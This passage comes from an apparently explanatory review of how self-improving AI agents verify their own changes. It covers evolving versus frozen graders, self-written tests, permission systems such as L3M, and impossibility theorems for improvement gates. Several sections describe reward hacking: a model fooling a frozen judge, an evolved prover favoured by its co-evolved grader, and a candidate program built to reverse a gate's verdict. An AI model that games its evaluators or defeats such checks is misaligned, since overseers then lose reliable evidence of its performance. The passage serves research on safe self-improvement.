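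Guo and colleagues also tested four models on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The sealed loop raised the final score in nine of the 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it in one. The largest gain was DeepSeek's on Ms. Pac-Man, from 204 to 1,092 points. GPT-5.5's score on Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640.

Other gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Gemini's average on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 1,572 to 1,713, but half the range of its unprotected runs was 1,652. GPT-5.5 scored 801 on the same game with the sealed loop, which is a small gain if its starting score was 779, but the paper also gives that score as 879. These tests compared the sealed loop only with no protection, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from having an outside check.

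### A limit on what the agent's evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit for gates that use only evidence the agent can see, including the policy, the tests, their results and the earlier verdicts. How useful this evidence is depends on how much it differs after good and bad changes.

Let *P*₊ be the probability distribution of this evidence when a change does no harm, and *P*₋ the distribution when the change makes the policy worse. A gate accepts some patterns of evidence and rejects the rest. Call the accepted set *E*. The probability of wrongly rejecting a harmless change is then

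α = 1 − *P*₊(*E*),

and the probability of wrongly accepting a harmful one is

β = *P*₋(*E*).

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [*P*₊(*E*) − *P*₋(*E*)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The expression in square brackets is one such difference, so it cannot exceed TV. Therefore

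α + β ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋).

Suppose the agent's tests pass after 90% of harmless changes and 70% of harmful ones, and nothing else the agent can see helps to distinguish them. The total variation distance is then 0.2, so the share of harmless changes a gate rejects and the share of harmful changes it accepts must add up to at least 0.8, and at least one must be 0.4 or higher. A gate that accepts every change whose tests pass rejects 10% of harmless changes and accepts 70% of harmful ones. If half of all proposed changes are harmless, about 56% of those it accepts will be harmless, compared with 50% if it accepted everything. A gate that accepted 10% of harmful changes would have to reject at least 70% of harmless ones.

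Guo and colleagues caution that this limit does not mean that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative, or that their sealed loop is the simplest or only solution. An extra signal helps only if it makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart in a way that matters in deployment, so a hidden check of the wrong games could be as uninformative as the agent's own tests.

The same algebra applies to any evidence, whoever produces it. Weng's agent could see the game score, which was highly informative about how well its policy played. The score remained informative through hundreds of edits because the agent could not change how the game awarded points. An agent that writes its own tests can shrink the distance over time, because each edit may remove a case that would have exposed a bad change.

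### Self-written tests in ordinary software

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers newer agents than GPT-5.5 and more practical work than Atari games. Ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each built 73 software features in successive stages. The agents ran their own tests but received no results from the hidden tests that followed each stage.

The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of the stages where the agent's last test passed and 45.2% of those where it failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the two hidden-test pass rates were almost identical, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

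These results give a rough estimate of the distance in the inequality. Among stages with a clear self-test result, the agents' tests passed for about 86% of the work that later succeeded and 82% of the work that later failed, so the distance is only about 0.04. A gate that used only this result would reject about 14% of good work and accept about 82% of bad work. The agents could see much more than whether their last test passed, so their evidence as a whole may be more informative.

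More thorough tests helped only a little. The hidden tests passed in 54.9% of stages when the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A test can examine the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result, particularly when the agent misunderstood the requirement before writing either the code or the test. Errors also carried over from one stage to the next. Among stages that followed a failure and ended with passing self-tests, only 24.5% also passed the hidden tests. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

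In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agents also attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem. In only 23 of those 321 stages had they checked this by running the same test on the starting code.

Self-written tests can also reject good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. GLM-5.2's suites failed 83.5% of the wrong implementations, the best result of the four, but only 42.2% of its suites passed a correct human-written implementation. Fable 5's suites passed the correct implementation 55.9% of the time but failed only 13.0% of the wrong ones. If Fable 5's suites decided what to accept, the rates of accepting wrong implementations and rejecting correct ones would add up to about 1.3, worse than the total of 1 from accepting everything. The estimates for wrong implementations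 are uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 repositories per model.

An agent can get feedback from tests it did not write. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) has agents improve policies for tasks such as navigation, driving and robotics by submitting them to a server, which runs practice episodes and returns the results. The server then uses hidden validation episodes to choose the best version and separate held-out episodes to score it. The agent can study in detail how its policy behaved in the practice episodes, much as Weng's agent did, but it does not write the evaluation that chooses the final version.

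## Freezing the grader or letting it change: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the sealed acceptance loop both use a frozen grader, an evaluator whose code or weights stay fixed for the whole run. Freezing the grader is the simplest way to keep scores comparable between rounds.

But freezing a grader only protects it from being changed, and a model can still learn to fool it. Zhou's model learned to write wrong answers that a frozen judge accepted. A supposedly frozen grader may also change during the run if it uses a company's hosted model, because the company can update that model.

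An agent can also reach a point where its grader no longer measures its progress. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that write research papers while keeping the reviewer fixed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers by the selected writer, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the reference data. The writer may have become very good, or it may only have learned to produce what this reviewer accepts. Nobody could tell which from the reviewer's score, or use it to identify an even better writer.

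Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against fixed arrangements. In most self-improving agents, people decide in advance what the agent practises, how it learns and how to measure its progress. Liu and van der Schaar expect these arrangements to fail when the tasks change, since a procedure that teaches reasoning may not teach motor skills. They also expect them to fail as the agent improves, because its ability to solve problems can improve faster than its ability to evaluate its own answers. They want agents to take over more of these decisions.

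One of Liu and van der Schaar's examples is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that chooses its own next task and outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. This is evidence for letting an agent decide what to practise, but much weaker evidence for letting it decide what counts as success, because Minecraft's rules determine whether the agent has crafted an item. They also warn that reward hacking becomes a greater risk as agents develop on their own, and call for oversight that develops with them. *DUET* (2026) applies a similar idea to grading. It alternately updates the prompts and skills of an agent and those of its grader, and limits how much each update can change.

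### How evaluators change between epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like Hyperagents, it keeps an archive of editable programs. Each program contains an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges such work, and an improver that can rewrite all three. The improver cannot edit the code that runs the search and records the scores.

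The search consists of periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which grades every task agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the improver writes new task agents and new evaluators. The system tests the new evaluators on a fixed reference, which Iacob and colleagues call an anchor. For paper reviewing, it consists of papers with known accept or reject decisions.
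3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best score on the reference takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the rest, such as results from running code against tests.

The third step uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so that a few lucky verdicts are not enough to win. If an evaluator has judged *S* reference items correctly and *F* incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*). An evaluator with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.53, while one with 70 out of 100 scores about 0.62. The second wins despite its lower raw accuracy because its score is based on more verdicts.

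Some error remains. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the whole reference, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. Then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within three points, a replacement could be up to six points worse than the evaluator it replaces. With exact scores, every replacement would be an improvement on the reference.

Erasing old scores prevents criterion drift within an epoch, because a lenient reviewer's scores never mix with those of its stricter successor. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, outdated scores accumulated and the system eventually stopped replacing its reviewer. Erasure requires extra evaluations, but the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and the gap between possible reviewer replacements doubles each time. Even if the system re-scored everything at every replacement, a search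 with a budget of *B* evaluations would need at most 2*B* repeat evaluations.

The task agents' scores remain incomparable across epochs. The reference can rank reviewers from different epochs because they all judge the same papers, but it does not rank writers. Iacob and colleagues therefore selected the best writer of each epoch and compared the winners afterwards with a fixed panel of judges.

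### Results against frozen evaluators

The main baseline combines Hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps its evaluators frozen. The table compares each system's best agents on tasks held out from the search.

| Task | Final judge | Frozen evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Hidden tests | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, short programming tasks | Hidden tests | 69.9% | 71.7% |
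| Writing research papers | Four model reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | Three model graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

The two coding results have the most trustworthy judges, but the gains are small. The Red Queen Gödel Machine solved 23 of DeepSWE's 28 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for the baseline. On Polyglot, it solved about three more tasks out of 166, although it used fewer tokens. The comparison also changes two things at once. The baseline had only the benchmark's tests to guide it, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine also had an evolving code reviewer. A reviewer that never changed might have helped as much.

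The gain in paper writing is much larger. At nearly the same search cost as the baseline, the new system's writer had 38.8% of its papers accepted. One of the four reviewers came from the new system itself, but without that reviewer the best evolved writer still leads the baseline, with acceptance rates of about 44% and 26%. The other three reviewers were also language models, however, and no person assessed the papers. The most generous reviewer had accepted 45% of a set of human-written papers but accepted 64% to 86% of the machine-written ones.

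A smaller experiment on proofs more clearly isolates the effect of replacing the evaluator. In the control, the improver could rewrite both the prover and the grader, but the grader that guided the search stayed fixed. The full system's prover scored 3.60 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67) and the control's scored 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). The full system's new grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs, and the control's agreed on 65.7%. Both differences favour changing the evaluator but could easily be due to chance.

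### The prover and its own grader

The proof-writing result in the table also depends on which graders were used. Iacob and colleagues compared their prover with the frozen-evaluator baseline and with a prover that people had designed for Olympiad problems. All three attempted the same 20 problems, and a panel of three graders scored the proofs. One of those graders had evolved alongside the new prover.

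| Prover | All three graders | Without the co-evolved grader |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-evaluator baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Human-designed | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 4.03 |

The evolved prover leads the human-designed one by 0.26 points when the panel includes the grader that co-evolved with it, but trails by 0.05 points when that grader is excluded. The published averages imply that the co-evolved grader gave the evolved prover about 4.95 points and the human-designed prover about 4.05. It also gave full marks to 12 of the evolved prover's 20 proofs, compared with 8 and 9 for the other two graders.

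The co-evolved grader could still be right. It agreed with human grades more often than the other two on a separate set of proofs. But none of those proofs came from the prover that evolved under its supervision, which had been selected for producing proofs that such graders scored highly. Chen and colleagues require an audit to use both independent tasks and an independent grader. This audit met the first requirement because its 20 problems were new to the search, but the co-evolved grader did not meet the second.

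The advantage over the frozen-evaluator baseline is less doubtful, since it is 0.43 points even without the co-evolved grader. However, the standard errors are around 0.4, and finding the better prover took about four times as much search. With an amount of search closer to the baseline's, the new system's prover scored 3.73, the same as the baseline.

### What the promoted reviewers let through

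A new evaluator only has to beat the current one, so it can be promoted and still be poor. This happened on DeepSWE, where the system changed its code reviewer 11 times and the reviewer's score on the reference rose from 0.03 to 0.48. DeepSWE has tests, so Iacob and colleagues could check each reviewer's verdicts against the test results. Every promoted reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches (proposed code changes) that failed the tests.

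The last reviewer was better but very strict. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, the results were:

| Reviewer | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | 89% | 85% |
| Last reviewer | 47% | 19% |

If one of these reviewers alone decided which patches to keep, its rate of rejecting good work plus its rate of accepting bad work would be 0.72 for the last reviewer and 0.96 for the earlier ones. That is hardly better than accepting everything, which gives a total of 1.

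This makes it harder to attribute the coder's improvement to better reviews. The search produced its best DeepSWE coder after only three of the 11 reviewer replacements. Although the reviewers' verdicts contained little information, developing a reviewer may have helped the coder in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared.

### Evaluators with ten reference items or none

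The Red Queen Gödel Machine had about 100 labelled items for choosing each evaluator, but many developers have far fewer. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Xing Zhang and colleagues observe that many real applications have no reliable metric at all. Their system builds one from small detectors, each of which detects a particular fault in an agent's output. It searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items, and it also uses the degree of consensus on unlabelled outputs. The resulting metric is a list of checks that a person can read.

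Ten items are easy to fit by accident. If each had a yes-or-no label, a random metric would match all ten about once in 1,024 times, so a search through 1,000 such metrics would have a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the finished metric on a second reference set that the search never uses, because only this set can show whether the metric generalizes or just fits the ten items.

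*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled references, because an agent at work usually has none. During a single task, its system revises the instructions of both an Actor, which does the work, and an Evaluator, which inspects the result. The Evaluator can open files and query applications instead of relying on the Actor's account. The task's requirements, the model's weights and the rules for accepting changes stay fixed.

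Before replacing the Evaluator, the system has the old and new versions inspect the same outputs. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares their reports twice, in opposite orders, and the system makes the replacement only if the reviewer selects the new version both times. The system adopts a new Actor only if it produces a new output that beats the alternatives under a similar rule. If the Evaluator rates an earlier output best, the system returns that output but does not adopt the new Actor.

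Lin and colleagues tested the method on office workflows (AutomationBench), banking customer service, and selected professional documents from the benchmark GDPval. Official checks scored the final outputs, and the agents did not see the results.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
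| Red Queen Gödel Machine, adapted to work without labels | 33.7% | 41.2% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing, Evaluator frozen | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the official scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Letting the Evaluator change improved scores on all three sets, but by only 1.3 to 2.4 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and on AutomationBench the runs varied by about two points, so the gain there could be chance. Most of the improvement over a single attempt remained when the Evaluator was frozen. The method in the last row used the official scores to choose its outputs, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives an idea of how much an agent loses by working without those scores.

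On AutomationBench, the method rejected 89.3% of the Actor updates that made the output worse, compared with 71.2% for the adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine. But about 22% of the updates it accepted were harmful, not counting those that made no difference. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. Fixed acceptance rules keep an agent from lowering the standard after a failure, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that the Actor, the Evaluator and the reviewer share. That is a real possibility here because all three run on the same model.

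The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that an agent can improve its work, without labels, by improving its own checks. The evidence of improvement still came from official checks that the agent could not alter, so the conclusion is narrower than the method's name suggests.

### Who may write the criteria

A reference is fixed only if the agent cannot change it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the scoring code was therefore kept outside the part that the improver could edit. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general way to enforce such boundaries. L3M is a system for running agents, written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their code. It lets agents write new tools for themselves but not give themselves new permissions.

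Its main rule is that nothing that can produce an effect may also authorise it. Only a person or a parent agent can write an agent's permissions, and a child agent starts with no more authority than its parent. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building and testing software, but only a person can approve the file. The approval is tied to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

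Applied to self-improvement, this rule would give someone other than the agent control over the specification and acceptance criteria the agent is trying to satisfy. The agent could propose a better test, but someone else would have to approve it before it counted. L3M also keeps a log of every tool call and result that only the system itself can write. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector of invented tool calls lacked this kind of record.

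Some of L3M's guarantees are proved, with stated limits. One theorem shows that no agent can grant itself permissions. There is no proof that agents cannot forge the tokens representing those permissions, which depends on how the software is built. The guarantees also don't ensure that the criteria are good. If a person approves a Makefile whose tests miss the most important fault, the system will protect those tests like any others.

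### Moving the claim up one level

The Red Queen Gödel Machine's improver rewrites the system's evaluators, but there is still good evidence about whether a new evaluator is better, because the reference labels stay the same. Verification therefore doesn't always fail when an agent can alter its check. The agent may change its evaluator if something it cannot alter decides whether the new one is an improvement. If the agent could also revise the reference, verifying those revisions would require another check that it cannot change.

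The modified claim gives less assurance, however. The reference tests the evaluator, and the evaluator then tests the agent. Suppose a share *c* of the agent's outputs resemble the reference items, and the evaluator is wrong about a share *e* of those and a share *u* of the others. Its overall error rate is

*ce* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

The reference gives an estimate of *e* but not of *u*. If *e* is 5% and half the outputs resemble the reference, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. The search may also lower *c* over time, because it rewards new kinds of output that the evaluator happens to score highly.

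Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good reference keeps evaluators accurate but limits them to the distinctions it already contains. For paper writing, they tried to get past this limit by collecting machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from accepting good reference papers, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting papers in this collection. The selected reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the frozen-evaluator baseline's more lenient reviewer.

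Iacob and colleagues regard the similar acceptance rates as a correction of the reviewer's bias towards machine-written text. That is right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody established. The writer worked from just the title and abstract of an existing paper, so its papers may have deserved a much lower rate. Some may also have been good, in which case the new rule rewarded reviewers for rejecting them. On DeepSWE, tests showed which reviewers were passing faulty code. To find the same fault in a paper reviewer, people would have to read and judge some of the machine-written papers.

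## What can be proved about a gate on self-modification

The gates described so far all rely on test results or judgements, so they sometimes accept changes that do not help. A gate could avoid this by requiring proof that a change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how a program could require such a proof for every change to its own code.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is normally the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs until one of them proves a statement of this form:

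utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the present code.

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. If the machine kept its present code, it could still find better rewrites later, so the proof also covers the option of waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

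The machine can rewrite the checker that approves its changes, but the existing checker must first approve the new one, using the existing axioms and utility function. No change supplies the grounds for its own acceptance, so the machine is not a counterexample to the second half of the claim. The guarantee depends on those axioms, because if they describe the environment wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change helps.

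According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber's method had no practical implementations yet in 2006. One obstacle is that nobody has axioms from which to prove how a language model will perform on next month's programming tasks. Another is the time the search takes. The method has the best possible order of running time, but that measure ignores a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program that generates the proof. With ten possible instructions and a program of 20 instructions, the factor is 10²⁰.

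Schmidhuber was not troubled by improvements that have no proof, because he thought people could not do much about them either. But people often adopt useful changes because they did well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests, and so gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### A candidate that reverses the gate's verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any automatic gate could be perfect. In their model, an agent is a program. A gate takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q* and always finishes with an answer of "accept" or "reject". Each program has a true score *J*, which may be impossible to compute. As with checks on answers, a sound gate accepts only improvements (candidates with *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*)), and a complete gate accepts all of them.

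Their first theorem states that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate, which it uses to work out the verdict on replacing *p* with *q*. It then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

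| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Is *q* better than *p*? | What the gate got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | It accepted a change that did not help |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | It rejected an improvement |

To do this, *q* needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

The gate cannot determine what *q* does by running it to completion, because *q* starts by running the gate, which runs *q* again, and so on. A gate that must always finish has to stop this process at some point and return an answer without *q*'s output.

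The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as one program can score higher than another. A benchmark success rate and an expected reward both qualify.

The candidate *q* in this proof never alters the gate. It only has to compute the gate's verdict, so it would defeat even a read-only gate running on another machine. Removing write access is therefore not enough to make a gate perfect.

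The two errors have different consequences, however. A sound gate would reject *q*, and the only harm would be a missed improvement. A person who overruled the gate would get a better program. The theorem is therefore compatible with the first half of the claim. An external check may be able to guarantee that every change it accepts is an improvement, but it would then miss some improvements.

### Search, randomness and secrecy

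A developer may need only one candidate that helps, rather than a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search procedure that reads the code of the program that generates the candidates. The procedure must return an improvement if the candidates include one, and may return "none" otherwise.

Their second theorem shows that this is also impossible. Suppose the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the search procedure returns it and 1 if not, and every other proposal is a copy of *p*. If the procedure returns the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is no better than *p*. If it returns a copy of *p*, nothing improves. If it returns "none", the first proposal outputs 1, so the procedure has missed an improvement.

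Adding randomness does not solve the problem. Suppose a gate flips coins and has at most a one-third chance of error on every candidate. If it flips ten coins, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and an ordinary program can simulate them all and take the majority verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. A candidate can also run this simulation and reverse the majority verdict, so the random gate is wrong about it at least half the time.

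Hiding the gate's code helps in a more limited way. A candidate that defeats the gate still exists, but an improver that cannot see the code may be unable to construct it. Moser and colleagues regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker that does not restore the guarantee. Secrecy also weakens with use, because each verdict makes the gate easier to predict. An improver that generated candidates without any information about the gate could not make them depend on the verdict, but few self-improvement loops work that way.

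A gate could also change its behaviour as it gains experience. For each state it can be in, some candidate defeats it, but that candidate may fail in the next state, so a changing gate could still be harder to exploit in practice.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because the model requires the gate to be a program. They leave open the possibility that human judgement helps, but do not show that people make reliable gates.

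### What time limits make possible

These results depend on programs being able to run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues' third theorem assumes that each candidate has at most *T* steps to answer, that the search procedure considers at most *B* candidates, and that the time for generating each one is also limited. The procedure can then run every candidate and return one that improves on *p*. It is sound, and it finds an improvement whenever there is one among the *B* candidates, but "improvement" now means a higher score within *T* steps.

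The candidate that reverses the verdict no longer works. If each of 50 candidates can run for up to 1,000 steps, running them all can take 50,000 steps. A candidate that tries to reproduce this process runs out of time after 1,000 steps and scores 0. Guessing the verdict by some shortcut would not help it, because the procedure records what the candidate does in its 1,000 steps. The procedure does not show what the candidate would do afterwards.

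Exact evaluation is also harder for an agent that acts in an environment. It requires the probability of every response from the environment and has to cover every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ histories. Real evaluations therefore use a sample of cases, which brings back errors due to chance.

### Updates that raise the benchmark score and lower the true one

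Even an exact gate can mislead when it accepts one update after another. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the score within the time limit and lowers the score without one. Here is the construction with six tasks:

| Version | Right and in time | Right but late | Wrong | Score with time limit | Score without time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
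| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The gate detects only the speedup, because the broken task was already too slow to count. It accepts all three updates, and the agent loses half of its ability.

Adding 94 tasks that every version solves quickly makes the example seem less artificial, because the agent no longer starts with a score of zero. The benchmark score then rises from 94% to 97%, while the share of tasks the agent can solve at all falls from 100% to 97%.

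Only the change in the score is misleading here. The benchmark never overstates the agent's ability, since a task solved within the time limit is also solved without one. Nobody tampers with the check, and no program tries to predict its verdict. The check also stays the same throughout, so this is not criterion drift.

The conclusion holds only if the score without a time limit is the one that matters. If users need an answer within ten minutes and the benchmark allows ten minutes, the updates are real improvements. For other cases, Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the example, a longer limit would expose the decline after the first update. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the improver adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

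### What the impossibility result leaves open

The first two theorems concern gates that must work for every possible program. A developer who allows only restricted changes, such as adjusting a few numerical settings, may be able to check those changes perfectly. The theorems also give no estimate of how often an ordinary improver would produce a candidate that defeats its gate.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They add an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, the result about search, and the limits under which guarantees return. Schmidhuber had already discussed Rice's theorem in connection with the Gödel machine. He considered the theorem's infinite range of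 cases irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts only candidates that come with a valid proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. With their simple score, proving an improvement requires proving that the current program never outputs 1. If that program runs forever, watching it can never prove this, and no fixed proof system can prove it for every such program.

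Gates that rely on evidence instead of proof also miss good changes if they have to be very safe. Guo and colleagues' total-variation limit applies to one such decision, and Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a long series of them. Suppose the gate sees a single number for each change, drawn from a bell curve that has the same width for all changes but a mean one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. Suppose also that the gate may accept only one unsafe change on average over the whole run, even if every proposal is unsafe. The table shows the best that any gate could do under these conditions. The last row is Scrivens's example, and the other two apply the same formula to shorter runs.

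| Number of proposals | Chance of accepting a safe change | Changes accepted if all are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87 |

A gate that proved half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in the last case. Better evidence can also raise the number accepted. If the two averages were four standard deviations apart, the formula would allow about 226,000. A developer who can run more tests on each candidate is therefore much less constrained than the table suggests.

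Scrivens also tested a gate that accepts a change to a model's weights only if, according to a mathematical bound, it is too small to make the behaviour unsafe. On GPT-2, an early and very small language model, the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that the estimates behind the bound were correct. Without estimates, the method worked only for updates to at most 17,408 parameters. A safe change may not improve the model, so a system would still need a separate test for improvement.

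### Agents that become too flexible for their data

A self-modifying agent can also change what kinds of rule it can learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates why this is risky with a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The program may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility, for example because the new polynomial fits the data better. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 points, so a program that reaches degree 19 can fit 20 examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

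The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, so here it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that enough examples will guarantee learning, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if the collection of all rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough, because an agent that can move between enough single-rule families can fit any set of labels, even though each family has dimension zero.

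They propose a gate with two conditions. The new version must stay within a collection of rules fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. Its error on *n* validation examples must also be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the improvement the developer wants and ε allows for chance. Up to a constant factor,

ε = √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The rule counts ε twice because the old version's error may look too high and the new version's too low. Every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. The guarantee covers all the rules in the collection at once, so it does not weaken as the agent tries more of them.

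The required improvement can be very large. With 10,000 validation examples, δ = 5% and the constant factor taken as 1, error must fall by about 7 percentage points plus τ for a collection with *K* = 10, and by about 63 points plus τ for one with *K* = 1,000. For a large neural network, this rule would probably never accept anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds predict. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but flexible agents may still learn. The gate's guarantee also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, which may not hold if the agent's changes affect the data it later receives.

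Wang and colleagues also require the gate to stay fixed unless every change to it preserves the limit on flexibility. Otherwise, an agent that gains utility from a better fit could have a reason to relax the limit. This is the second half of the claim in a statistical setting. They point out that whatever protects the gate also needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

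### Conditions for accepting a successor

Lu gives an acceptance rule that does not require a limit on the agent's flexibility. Instead, it requires new test tasks for every decision. The old and new versions both attempt the same *m* tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and the gate accepts the new version if

average gain > τ + *b* + √(2 ln(1/δ) / *m*).

Here τ is the gain the developer wants in actual use, and *b* is an allowance for how much the evaluation might overstate that gain. The last term allows for chance. If *b* is large enough, the probability of accepting a version whose real gain is τ or less is at most δ. The rule can reject many good changes, so it is sound with high probability but not complete.

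The developer must choose the candidate and the number of tasks before seeing any results. Adding tasks until the candidate passes would invalidate the guarantee, because the candidate would have several opportunities to pass by luck.

A loop that makes many decisions also needs an error budget, because the risks can add up. To keep the total risk over 100 decisions to 5%, the developer can allow each decision a 0.05% risk. Rejected candidates also count against the budget, because the gate could have accepted them by mistake. With 1,000 tasks, the margin for chance is 7.7 percentage points for a single decision at 5% risk and 12.3 points for each of the 100 decisions at 0.05% risk.

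The margin grows slowly with the number of decisions, but each decision needs new tasks, so a hundred decisions at 1,000 tasks each need 100,000 tasks. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 6,100 tasks per decision, or 610,000 in all. By comparison, each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run attempted at most 200 tasks. Lu's formula is cautious, and a method that used the observed variation in the gains could need fewer tasks if the two versions usually got the same score.

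Adding more tasks does not reduce *b*. Lu gives the example of an evaluation that always shows a gain of 1, the largest possible, for a change that actually causes a loss of 1. Further testing only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The correct allowance is 2, and with it the rule never accepts the change.

The value of *b* has to come from information outside the evaluation. In the six-task example, each update raises the score with the time limit by a sixth and lowers the score without it by a sixth, so *b* must be at least a third. That allowance would block all three updates, but a developer would have to run some of the tasks without the time limit to learn that it was needed.

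## Holdout tests that are used again and again

Lu's acceptance rule needs new test tasks for every decision, which can mean hundreds of thousands of tasks for a hundred decisions. Most developers instead score every candidate on the same few hundred or few thousand tasks. Even if the agent can't read or edit these tasks, the scores become less reliable as they are reused to choose which changes to keep. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep lucky ones, and an agent that sees the scores can use them to fit its changes to these particular tasks.

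### A rising score from useless changes

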